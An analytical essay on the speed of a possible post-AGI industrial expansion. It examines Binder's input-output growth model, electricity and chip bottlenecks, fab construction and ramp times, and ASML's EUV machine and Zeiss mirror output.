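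The planner's final goal matters little. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to get a large amount of any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of sectors first and switch to that product at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem. Machinery and metals therefore expand first. They double within months because today's economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires, and their output can go straight into expanding them. Construction is slower, and utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the sectors that growth depends on. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their present output, without allowing for construction lags.

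| Scenario | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Central labour costs, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Central labour costs, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Binder says utilities lag because electricity is already a large part of the economy, so fewer resources can be redirected to it, and because each dollar of electricity requires a lot of equipment. Longer hours at utilities can't help much, since by his figures they already run about 140 hours a week, against 40 in construction. Running every plant day and night still shortens the first doubling by almost two years, probably because the factories that make power equipment can then produce more of it.

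Lags add most of that time back. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for robot construction crews, which would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. With a half-year lag and half of all output going into investment, utilities double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30% going into investment, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and the materials in a house are of little use in a factory.

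Electricity grows slowly at first in this model, but its growth has no ceiling, so it mainly determines when rapid growth starts. The first doubling takes several years because few industries today make equipment for power plants. Once machinery, metals and construction have grown, they can build power plants as fast as the rest of the economy needs them, and later doublings take little more than a year.

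The four-year figure also assumes that the fuel mix does not change. Binder estimates that the remaining oil could support only about one doubling of the world's capital stock, so a longer expansion would have to switch to other energy. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity throughout the economy would raise electricity demand by 42%, making the economy more dependent on its slowest sector. At projected 2030 costs, an economy run entirely on nuclear power could grow at 0.50 a year, and one run on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at 0.45, compared with 0.79 with today's fuels. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

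### Queues for power equipment

In the third instalment, Binder deliberately sets each lag by the time it takes to make an item, not by the time between order and delivery. Electricity companies already wait several years for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, but the model counts only the time it takes to make one, about three months. It treats ships, aircraft and turbines in the same way.

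This is the right choice for the long-run growth rate. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300. A new customer waits three years, but for most of that time the transformer doesn't exist, so no steel or copper is tied up in it. The queue exists because the factory is too small for current demand. If new production lines tripled its output after a year, the 300 orders would be finished in 20 months.

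The choice is harder to defend for the first few years, when the economy has only today's transformer factories. The 71-sector model can't represent this shortage because it puts transformers in the same sector as other electrical equipment and household appliances, so capacity to make washing machines counts as capacity to make transformers. The first doubling of electricity could therefore take four years plus the time needed to build and equip more transformer factories.

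Much of the delay may come from manufacturers' reluctance to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on data-centre supply chains, puts the main turbine makers' combined capital spending at about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If data-centre builders paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra money would cover 20 years of that spending. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so paying double for faster delivery might easily be worthwhile. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't show how quickly a turbine maker could expand if it took the money.

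Buyers can also avoid delays by ordering early. According to TSMC, as quoted in the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, its cloud-computing customers say they started working on their power supply five or six years ago and now regard TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. In Binder's results, by contrast, electricity is the slow sector and chips are not. But these customers are building AI data centres, which use far larger numbers of advanced chips per dollar than a whole industrial economy would.

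### Are chips hidden in the data?

A reader commenting on Binder's first instalment wrote that doubling leading-edge chip production could well be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology might be difficult. On balance the reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought the possible bottleneck deserved analysis.

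Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his first instalment concerns an economy whose equipment already suits rapid growth. He saw no reason why chips would limit such an economy, because they are a small part of the capital needed, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and a sector with long lead times can compensate by producing more in parallel. He hadn't investigated in detail, though, and said he might be missing a chip bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". He said this should be easy to fix and put it on his to-do list. He assumed that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain, and accepted that a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably.

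A follow-up comment said the question was whether much higher spending can make up for the difficulty of expanding "a very complex sector with long lead times". It added that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. Another commenter asked whether the concern applied only to leading-edge chips, since EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly while older kinds of chip would be much easier.

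Binder's first argument, that chips are a small part of capital, needs more detailed data than the tables provide. The tables list what chip makers buy in the course of production separately, but the figures for buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 sectors gets the average of its broad industry. A fab is therefore assumed to have the same equipment per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronic products. Since a modern fab is one of the most expensive factories in the world, this probably understates how much capital chips need. The transition model doesn't treat chips as a separate sector.

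Lithography machines are even harder to see in the tables, which divide all equipment and structures into about 60 types, from office buildings to trucks, none of them specific to lithography. The data also date from 2017, before chip makers used EUV in volume production. Binder assumes a closed economy, so the model treats a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands as if American machinery makers could supply it with their usual mix of inputs. The tables also don't show that ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

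Coarser data can make growth look slower as well as faster. Assuming free labour and plants running as they do now, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 from 398 sectors, 0.57 from 71, and 0.54 from the 45-sector tables he uses for international comparison. He attributes the last gap to averaging, which hides the sub-industries that need the least capital as well as those that need the most. None of the three versions separates fabs from the rest of electronics, so we can learn little about chips from the comparison.

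Binder tests some other sectors directly. To allow for poorer deposits, he multiplies the capital that mining needs and recalculates the growth rate. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. If oil and gas needed 20 times as much, it would fall to 0.23, because they already take up much more capital. The same test for chips would show how far the average understates the capital they need. It would not show what happens if extra money can't buy more lithography machines, because the model can't represent that limit.

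His second argument, that parallel capacity offsets long lead times, is right as long as the capacity can be multiplied. In the model it always can, because every entry in B is a fixed ratio, so ten times the investment in fabs yields ten times the capacity once the lag has passed. But ten times as many advanced fabs would need about ten times as many EUV machines, and the single company that makes them would have to expand. Phenomenal World (2023) traces ASML's position largely to its willingness to keep investing over the long term, after the US government withdrew funding and Intel realised that it couldn't finance the technology alone. That history suggests that money matters a great deal but took many years to have its effect.

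A shortage of skilled people may also prevent money from buying capacity quickly. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a study of the next decade of chip manufacturing by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that a significant expansion is plausible, but that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that new manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative AI computing by 2034. Binder's model leaves out this bottleneck because it assumes that AI does all the work. That is reasonable for work that an AI could learn from manuals and data, but AI systems would also need time to acquire skills that come from years of running particular machines.

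In his August article, Binder answers a similar objection about labour. If humans still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. There is less scope to reassign EUV machines. Chip makers could switch some of them from phone chips to AI chips, but automating the rest of the economy would not free up any more.

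Chips would run short sooner if growth were faster than in the first instalment. In the third instalment, Binder lets industries adapt their methods to an automated economy. Tying up capital is expensive when growth is fast, so they build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Robot labour is cheap, so they use more of it in place of other equipment. He estimates that growth could then reach 1 to 2 a year. In the earlier example, the industry starts with four times the chips it needs and chip output grows by 30% a year. At a growth rate of 0.68, the surplus lasts 3.3 years. At 1.28, Binder's estimate for both changes combined, it lasts 1.4 years. The 1.28 is much less certain than the 0.68, and Binder warns that the effect of cheap labour in particular shouldn't be taken too seriously.

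Binder has not yet published the separate chip calculation. The third instalment gives chips their own lags, but neither it nor the August article estimates how fast chip output could expand from today's base. The advertised topics of his interview on Forethought's podcast (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) included raw materials and the thermodynamic limits to growth, but not chips. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

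## How long does a chip factory take to build and fill, and what could shorten it?

A new leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, gave analysts these figures on the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 and said there were "no shortcuts," according to SemiWiki. That makes three to five years from groundbreaking to full output. Binder's main scenario assumes that AI would end regulatory delay and cut commissioning to about a third of its present length. Whether that is reasonable depends on what takes up the time now.

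### From an empty site to full output

The builder first needs a site that is free of vibration and has plenty of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge one uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. In the United States, permits for a larger fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Land is cheap compared with the machines, and chip makers often buy extra land so that they can expand later.

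The most detailed construction timetable is in *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* by iFactory, a software vendor, and is only indicative. It allows 12 to 18 months for the shell and main utilities, 6 to 12 for the pipes and ducts that feed the machines, and another 6 to 12 to install the machines and qualify them, which means proving that they work as they should. The total of 24 to 42 months roughly matches Wei's two to three years. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives a longer build time of three to five years, with 6,000 construction workers.

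The building accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's cost, according to Quartz, and nearly two-thirds of that pays for air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water. These services therefore account for roughly 13 to 20% of the total, and the rest of the building for 7 to 10%. Machines make up most of the remaining 70 to 80%.

A large fab can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, which makes about 100,000 connections for power, gases, water and exhaust. The first two figures come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build close to 300 fabs, as cited in Semiconductor Digest. Each EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The Samsung engineer says the wait for one is 12 to 18 months, so a chip maker has to order while the shell is still being built.

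Once the machines are in place, engineers run them for weeks or months to expose faults that take time to appear. Then they send test wafers through the whole process, which can take months. Output rises slowly to full capacity because engineers need many rounds of test wafers to find and fix the causes of defects.

### Why fabs go up faster in Taiwan

Between 1990 and 2020, the average new fab took 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey calculated this from an industry database of 635 fabs, excluding permitting time and expansions of existing sites. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, taking 675 days on average, and Taiwan averaged 642 days.

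Exyte's figures show a wider gap between the United States and Taiwan. Blaschitz estimates that going from permits and design to the first wafers takes 38 months for a US fab and 34 for a European one, but describes a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20. The Taiwanese figure may not include permits, which could explain much of the difference. VerWey's averages exclude permits for every country, and US fabs still take nine months longer than Taiwanese ones.

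TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first fab in Japan, in Kumamoto, took two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024. The two fabs aren't equivalent, though, because Kumamoto makes older kinds of chip that don't need EUV.

Besides permits, Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* blames the slower American pace on builders not working around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* points to a shortage of people who know how to build fabs, since the United States had gone more than 20 years without building them at large scale. Blaschitz considers experience the most important factor. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail a Western contractor would expect, because the crews do the same work every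 day.

### Terafab, a newcomer's attempt

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip factory in Texas about as fast as such factories are built in Taiwan. The factory, Terafab in Grimes County, is supposed to have more than 100 million square feet of floor space and make logic and memory chips below 2 nanometres. The companies want a working test chip from a research line in Austin by about May or June 2027 and mass production at Terafab in the third quarter of 2028, according to the Russian article *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026).

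The project is in the early stages of construction. SpaceX broke ground on the research line in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*. Xataka's *Elon Musk acaba de empezar a construir el edificio más grande* reports that Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, ranked Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October. In late November, a local broadcaster described cleared land, wider access roads and heavy site traffic, according to Pressecop24's *TEXAS*. County officials were still reviewing permits in early December, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*.

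Mass production in the third quarter of 2028 would come 21 to 23 months after an October 2026 start, about the average for Taiwan. At the American average for the 2010s, production would begin in spring 2029, followed by Wei's one to two years of ramp-up. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX, both headed by Elon Musk, has run a leading-edge fab, but Intel is a partner, and Musk said in October that TSMC was in talks too. The first phase is also less unusual than the plan for the whole site, since its $16.8 billion is below the $20 billion or more that Exyte gives for one modern fab.

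### How fast wafer capacity is growing

The trade association SEMI tracks more than 1,600 fabs and production lines. The third-quarter edition of its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that total capacity will grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects slightly faster growth in capacity for wafers 300 millimetres across, the standard size for modern chips. SEMI (2025) forecast that leading-edge capacity, at nodes of 7 nanometres and below, would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Company figures in Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* show TSMC's newest nodes growing much faster.

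| Capacity | Forecast growth a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wafer sizes, 2026–27 | 5–6% | 12–14 years |
| 300 mm wafers, 2027–29 | about 8% | 9 years |
| 7 nm and below, 2024–28 | about 14% | 5 years |
| TSMC's 2 nm-class nodes, to 2028 | 70% | 1.3 years |

The first two rows matter most for controller chips and the last two for AI accelerators. The 70% is growth from a very small base, because TSMC has only just begun making 2-nanometre chips. Some advanced capacity also comes from existing fabs, where TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. This conversion adds no wafers to the world total. Wafer counts also don't measure computing power, which rises with each new node even when the number of wafers stays the same.

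Equipment spending has responded to demand much more than capacity has. SEMI forecasts that chip makers will spend $159 billion on equipment in 2026, 29% more than in 2025. Between its second- and third-quarter editions, SEMI raised its forecast of 2027 equipment spending from $166 billion to $180 billion, but raised its forecast of capacity growth that year only from 5% to 6%. Part of the money probably goes to fabs that will open later, and part to newer nodes, where each wafer needs more expensive equipment.

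### What the memory shortage shows about response time

Memory chips are the clearest current example of demand exceeding what fabs can make. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and makers of phones, PCs and game consoles now pay more for memory too. SK Hynix of South Korea, the second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030. It has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

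That date fits the construction times. SEMI expects spending on memory equipment to rise by 32% in 2026. Wei's estimate is three to five years from groundbreaking to full output, so fabs started in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Micron, an American memory maker, picked a builder for the first phase of its New York plant only in June 2026 (Quirke 2026, *Bechtel to build $100bn semiconductor plant, biggest in US*). At that pace, the plant would reach full output in mid-2029 at the earliest.

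SK Hynix broke ground on its Indiana plant in August 2026, 20 months after the US government finalised grants for the project. The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2029 for volume production. That is about three years from groundbreaking for a plant that will stack and package memory chips rather than make the wafers.

But memory makers aren't building as fast as they could afford to. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 80% of its revenue. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains. Its share price has fallen by half since the middle of the year because investors fear that AI spending will slow. After earlier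 gluts, the company has good reason not to double its fabs because of one boom.

The shortage is therefore better evidence of how fast memory output grows when companies must pay for fabs years before they know chip prices than of how fast it could grow. SK Hynix also has an interest in forecasting scarcity, because it gains when customers expect shortages and sign long contracts. A planner with guaranteed demand could start more fabs sooner, but even then few would reach full output before 2029.

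### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer's forecast for advanced chips assumes that AI does all office work at ten times human speed. Under the same assumption, the chip industry's total capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of the 7% that SEMI forecast in 2025.

An engineer with more than three years' experience building AI tools for fabs reports that, however good the analysis, engineers still have to wait for test wafers. Leading fabs have historically needed one to two years to bring yields up. During construction, concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Humanoid robots would add little inside a working fab, because leading-edge fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair. The engineer suggests that perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. A shortage of technicians isn't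 a hard limit, since entry-level training can take as little as 8 to 10 weeks.

The engineer gets the growth figure by assuming that AI would raise the growth rate by 20 to 30%, which takes it from 7 to between 8.4 and 9.1. The engineer calculates the figures for advanced chips the same way, and doesn't derive the 20 to 30% from the length of any stage of construction. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the list of bottlenecks and much less confident about what AI would do to output.

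The post is also inconsistent about one of its inputs, ASML's output of EUV machines, which it gives as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure must be the intended one, because 65 a quarter is 260 a year, and 260 machines at $300 million each would cost $78 billion, about half of what SEMI expects all chip makers to spend on equipment in 2026.

The effect is likely to be small over so short a period, whatever the AI can do, because a fab takes at least two years to build and nearly all the capacity that will open in that time is already under construction. After three years, the engineer's faster growth would leave the world with only 4 to 6% more capacity. Ordinary demand has already moved the forecasts by almost as much. In 2025 SEMI forecast that 300 mm capacity would grow 7% a year to 2028, and its latest forecast is about 8% a year for 2027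 to 2029. Over a decade, fabs planned by AI systems and built by robots would make up a growing share of the total, which the engineer's figures don't cover.

### Which stages robots could shorten

The table sorts the stages by what would speed them up. Crews working day and night shorten jobs that are mostly labour. Parallel work means overlapping stages or doing many similar jobs at once.

| Stage | Time today | What would shorten it | What remains |
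|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 12–18 months for larger US fabs | Neither | Legal review, unless the law changes |
| Shell and main utilities | 12–18 months | Round-the-clock crews | Concrete curing |
| Cleanroom, pipes and ducts | 6–12 months | Round-the-clock crews and parallel work | Final cleaning and air tests |
| Delivery of machines | 12–18 months from order for EUV | Parallel work, by ordering early | The suppliers' total output |
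| Installation and hook-up | 6–12 months, including qualification | Round-the-clock crews and parallel work | Setting up the most complex machines |
| Qualification | Weeks to months | Neither, for the most part | Test running and test wafers |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months | Neither, for the most part | Repeated trials, each taking up to months |

Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build. A crew of 6,000 (Intel's figure), each working 2,000 hours a year, would need two and a half to three and a third years, close to the time Intel's fabs take. The same number of robots working every hour of the year at a human pace would need seven to nine months. In practice they would take longer, because crews have to wait for concrete, for deliveries and for one another. Experienced people can build much faster, as a fab completed in 20 months in Taiwan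 shows, and robots could copy what one crew had learned to all the others.

There is also good evidence that builders can work in parallel. The largest fabs in VerWey's data, which can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region, compared with 682 days for fabs of all sizes. Builders evidently handle a bigger fab by putting more people on it. Better planning would also help. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a detailed digital model of the fab before construction to find clashes early. An AI that did all office work could do most of this planning.

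Suppose robots cut construction and qualification together from two or three years to one, and the ramp still took one to two. A fab would then reach full output two to three years after groundbreaking instead of three to five. If companies started the same number of fabs as they would have otherwise, capacity would rise once, but its long-run growth rate would stay the same. For example, in an industry growing by 8% a year, opening every fab two years sooner would leave capacity about 17% higher. A self-replicating industry would gain more, because each fab's output could go into building others sooner. In the earlier example in which a plant makes ten times its own value a year, cutting the lag from four years to two shortens the doubling time from a year to seven and a half months.

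The ramp would then be the longest stage, but several fabs can ramp up at the same time. TSMC, for example, is bringing its 2-nanometre process into production at five fab phases in the first year. More fabs would, however, need more EUV machines.

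## How fast can the output of lithography machines and their mirrors grow?

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, plans to raise its yearly output by about 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028. At 30% a year, output would double in about 2.6 years. That growth rate is about twice what SEMI forecasts for chip capacity at the newest nodes, but much lower than the yearly doubling that Forethought and Binder estimate for a fully automated industry. ASML is getting the increase mostly by making better use of buildings it already has, and its next site won't open until 2029.

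### How an EUV machine prints a layer

Nearly every material absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, including air and the glass in ordinary lenses. The light therefore has to travel through a near-vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

The light comes from droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, which a generator shoots into a vacuum chamber at a rate of about 50,000 a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which a bowl-shaped mirror collects.

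More mirrors guide the light onto the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. Six more mirrors, the projection optics, shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, which lies on a stage that floats on magnetic fields. The wafer and mask move in opposite directions as the light prints the pattern on about a hundred rectangles, one after another. ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, handles 230 wafers an hour, or one in less than 16 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Each layer has to land within about a nanometre of the one below it.

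Each mirror is coated with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing makes these reflections reinforce one another, but a mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, including the one off the mask, about 2% of the light is left (0.7¹¹). If each surface reflected 71% instead of 70%, about 17% more light would reach the wafer, and the machine could print faster.

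### Why the machine is hard to copy

An EUV machine is usually said to have more than 100,000 parts, but the total depends on how finely they are counted. Trumpf, the German company that makes the main laser, counts about 450,000 parts in the laser alone. The laser amplifies weak pulses of infrared light to tens of kilowatts. ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys most of the parts from thousands of suppliers. The mirrors come from Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of the German optics company Zeiss. ASML owns just under a quarter of Zeiss SMT.

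Neither supplier has a ready replacement. A rival would have to develop the laser, tin source, mirrors and stage, and then make them work together, which is one reason China's effort to build its own EUV machine has taken years.

ASML assembles each machine in a cleanroom bay that it calls a cabin, tests it, takes it apart and ships it. Reassembling and qualifying it at the customer's fab takes months. About 250 engineers spent roughly six months on the first machine of the newest type, called High-NA. These machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for standard "low-NA" machines, so their optics collect a wider cone of light and print finer detail. ASML expected to ship only four or five High-NA machines in 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript of its July earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), so nearly all the growth so far is in standard machines.

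### How Zeiss makes a mirror

A mirror with the wrong shape blurs the pattern, because light waves that take different paths to the wafer arrive out of step. For a sharp image, the combined error of the projection optics has to stay near a quarter of a nanometre, about a fiftieth of the wavelength. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because the light travels to the surface and back. Independent errors on six mirrors add up to about √6, or 2.4, times the error on one. Each surface therefore has to be accurate to about

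0.25 / (2 × 2.4) ≈ 0.05 nanometres.

This is about a quarter of the width of a silicon atom. Such precision is achievable because the figure describes the average height of patches that contain many atoms. If a mirror 40 centimetres across were enlarged to the length of Germany, about 850 kilometres, an error of this size would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

| Step | What happens | What it mostly takes |
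|---|---|---|
| Blank | A glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when warm cools slowly | Furnace time |
| Shaping | Computer-controlled tools grind and polish the surface | Machine time |
| Measuring | An interferometer compares light from the mirror with a reference beam and maps the errors | Machine time, and skill in telling the mirror's errors from the instrument's |
| Correcting | A beam of ions removes material from the high spots | Machine time |
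| Coating | A vacuum chamber deposits the molybdenum and silicon layers | Machine time, and skill in setting up the process |
| Mounting | Technicians fix the mirrors in a frame, align them and test the whole set | Skill and time on a test stand |

Zeiss measures and corrects each mirror repeatedly until it passes, so one mirror can take months. Each machine has six projection mirrors, so ASML needs about 390 for its 2026 output and would need 660 for 110 machines a year, which is still fewer than two a day. Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once if it has enough furnaces, ion-beam machines and measuring chambers. Its growth therefore probably depends on how long it takes to build and calibrate another measuring chamber and to train people to use it.

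Measuring chambers need very few of the chips they help to make, so the time needed to build them and the supply of skilled people probably limit their growth more than materials do.

### Is Zeiss the limit?

Reports from 2026 disagree on whether suppliers such as Zeiss limit ASML's output of EUV machines. In July, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported that Zeiss SMT was expanding in Germany to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output. In September, JPMorgan analysts met ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and concluded that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble the machines and that the supply chain was keeping up (Sterling, *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, 2026). In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that its suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor (Khaleej Times, *ASML's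 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026).

The accounts are compatible if Zeiss is expanding fast enough to cover ASML's plans up to 2028. But the September and October statements both come from ASML's management, which has an interest in reassuring investors, and they concern only the output ASML currently plans. Zeiss could have enough capacity for 110 machines a year and still be the bottleneck if ASML tried to build 200.

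Optics have already held ASML back once, because in 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers turned out to want. Dassen said on the July call that this was why ASML started 2026 weakly, and that it would make up most of the shortfall in the second half. The optics supply therefore took at least several months to respond to a change in the forecast, although ASML doesn't seem to have needed a new factory.

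### ASML's output and its plans

| Year | EUV machines | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | |
| 2019 | 26 | +44% |
| 2020 | 31 | +19% |
| 2021 | 42 | +35% |
| 2022 | 40 | −5% |
| 2023 | 53 | +33% |
| 2024 | 44 | −17% |
| 2025 | 48, including 44 low-NA | +9% |
| 2026 | about 65 low-NA | +48% (low-NA only) |
| 2027, planned | about 85 low-NA | about +30% |
| 2028, under study | about 110 low-NA | about +30% |

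The figures up to 2025 are sales that ASML booked in each year, though machines sometimes left the factory in a different year. The total for 2025 comes from Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and the low-NA figure from Tom's Hardware. The 2026 capacity and the two 30% steps come from the July results of ASML (2026).

ASML sold between 40 and 53 machines a year from 2021 to 2025, then raised low-NA output by nearly half in one year. Fouquet told shareholders in April 2026 that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In October he said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. According to Khaleej Times, ASML is considering adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110 planned for 2028, which would bring the total to about 122, or 44% more than in 2027.

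Most of the wait for a new machine is now time spent in the order queue. By July 2026, ASML had nearly filled its 2027 capacity and was taking many orders for 2028, so a new customer could wait two years.

On the July call, Fouquet said that ASML could achieve both 30% increases within its existing buildings. Some of its cabins held prototypes and research machines, and moving these elsewhere frees space for production. ASML is also trying to shorten the time each machine spends in a cabin. Dassen said that suppliers had already invested heavily in the items that take longest to expand, and the task now was to get the most out of those investments.

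Such gains can't continue indefinitely. With a fixed number of cabins, raising output by 30% requires each machine to spend 23% less time in its cabin. A second 30% increase would bring the total cut to 41%, and a third to 54%. Moving prototypes out frees cabins and makes the necessary cuts smaller, but a company can do this only once.

Further growth needs new buildings. ASML began building a second large campus, in Eindhoven, on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Khaleej Times reports that the first phase should come online in 2029. That would be about 2.3 to 3.3 years after construction began, roughly as long as it takes to build a fab.

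Chip output depends on all the EUV machines in use, and that stock grows more slowly than ASML's yearly output. ASML sold 302 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025. If none wear out, adding 65 low-NA machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 562, which is growth of about 23% a year. The stock would grow by 30% a year only after output had grown that fast for many years.

Controller chips depend less on ASML, because the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also sell DUV machines. ASML can make about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028.

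### Getting more from each machine

Newer models print faster. Dassen estimated that the 30% more EUV machines planned for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the machines shipped in 2026, because ASML will stop shipping an older, slower model. That is a one-time gain, so added capacity probably won't keep growing at 45% a year, a rate that would double it every 1.9 years. The next model, the NXE:3800F, is due in early 2027 and handles 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one.

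Chip makers can also upgrade the machines they already have. Tom's Hardware notes that upgrades can add capacity considerably sooner than new machines or new fabs. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above its forecast, because demand for upgrades was strong. If upgrades made the 302 machines sold since 2018 print 10% faster on average, the gain would equal about 30 new machines, nearly half of a year's output at the 2026 rate.

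The number of EUV layers per chip is also rising, which uses up part of the gain in printing capacity. Memory makers now use EUV for some layers that used to need several DUV steps, and newer logic nodes need more EUV layers too. If the number of EUV layers per wafer grew by 10% a year, 30% annual growth in printing capacity would allow only about 18% annual growth in wafer output.

### How many machines a million AI chips would need

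An EUV machine running at 230 wafers an hour for a whole year would print about 2 million layers, counting each layer on each wafer separately. Real machines print fewer because they stop for maintenance and because the finest layers need more light than the rated speed assumes. If they manage 40% of the maximum, they print about 800,000 layers a year.

Suppose also that an accelerator contains two large logic chips. At 42 working chips a wafer, as in the earlier example of yield, and 20 EUV layers a wafer, they need 2/42 × 20 ≈ 1 layer of printing. The accelerator might also have 96 memory chips. If a memory wafer yields 400 of them and needs five EUV layers, they take another 1.2. Adding half as much again for the processors and networking chips that accelerators work with brings the total to about 3.2 layers per accelerator. One machine would then support

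800,000 / 3.2 = 250,000 accelerators a year,

and a million accelerators a year would need about four machines. Only the rated speed in this estimate is a published figure. The rest are round numbers for illustration, and changing them within reason gives anything from two machines to eight.

At four machines for every million accelerators made per year, the 85 machines planned for 2027 could add capacity for about 21 million accelerators a year if chip makers used them for nothing else. But 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from memory makers, and phones and PCs also need advanced chips.

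EUV machines cost little compared with the chips they help to make. Tom's Hardware reports third-quarter revenue of $4.59 billion from 17 of them, an average of $270 million each. At that price, the four machines in the estimate would cost about $1.1 billion. They would last for many years, and the million accelerators they help to make each year would sell for $30 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Chip makers could therefore pay far more for faster delivery.

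### A physical limit, or caution about demand?

ASML did not expect this much demand. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be below those of 2025, which came to €32.7 billion, so it had little reason to start a new campus that year. Its forecast for 2026 sales then rose to €34–39 billion in January 2026, €43–45 billion in July and €44–45 billion in October.

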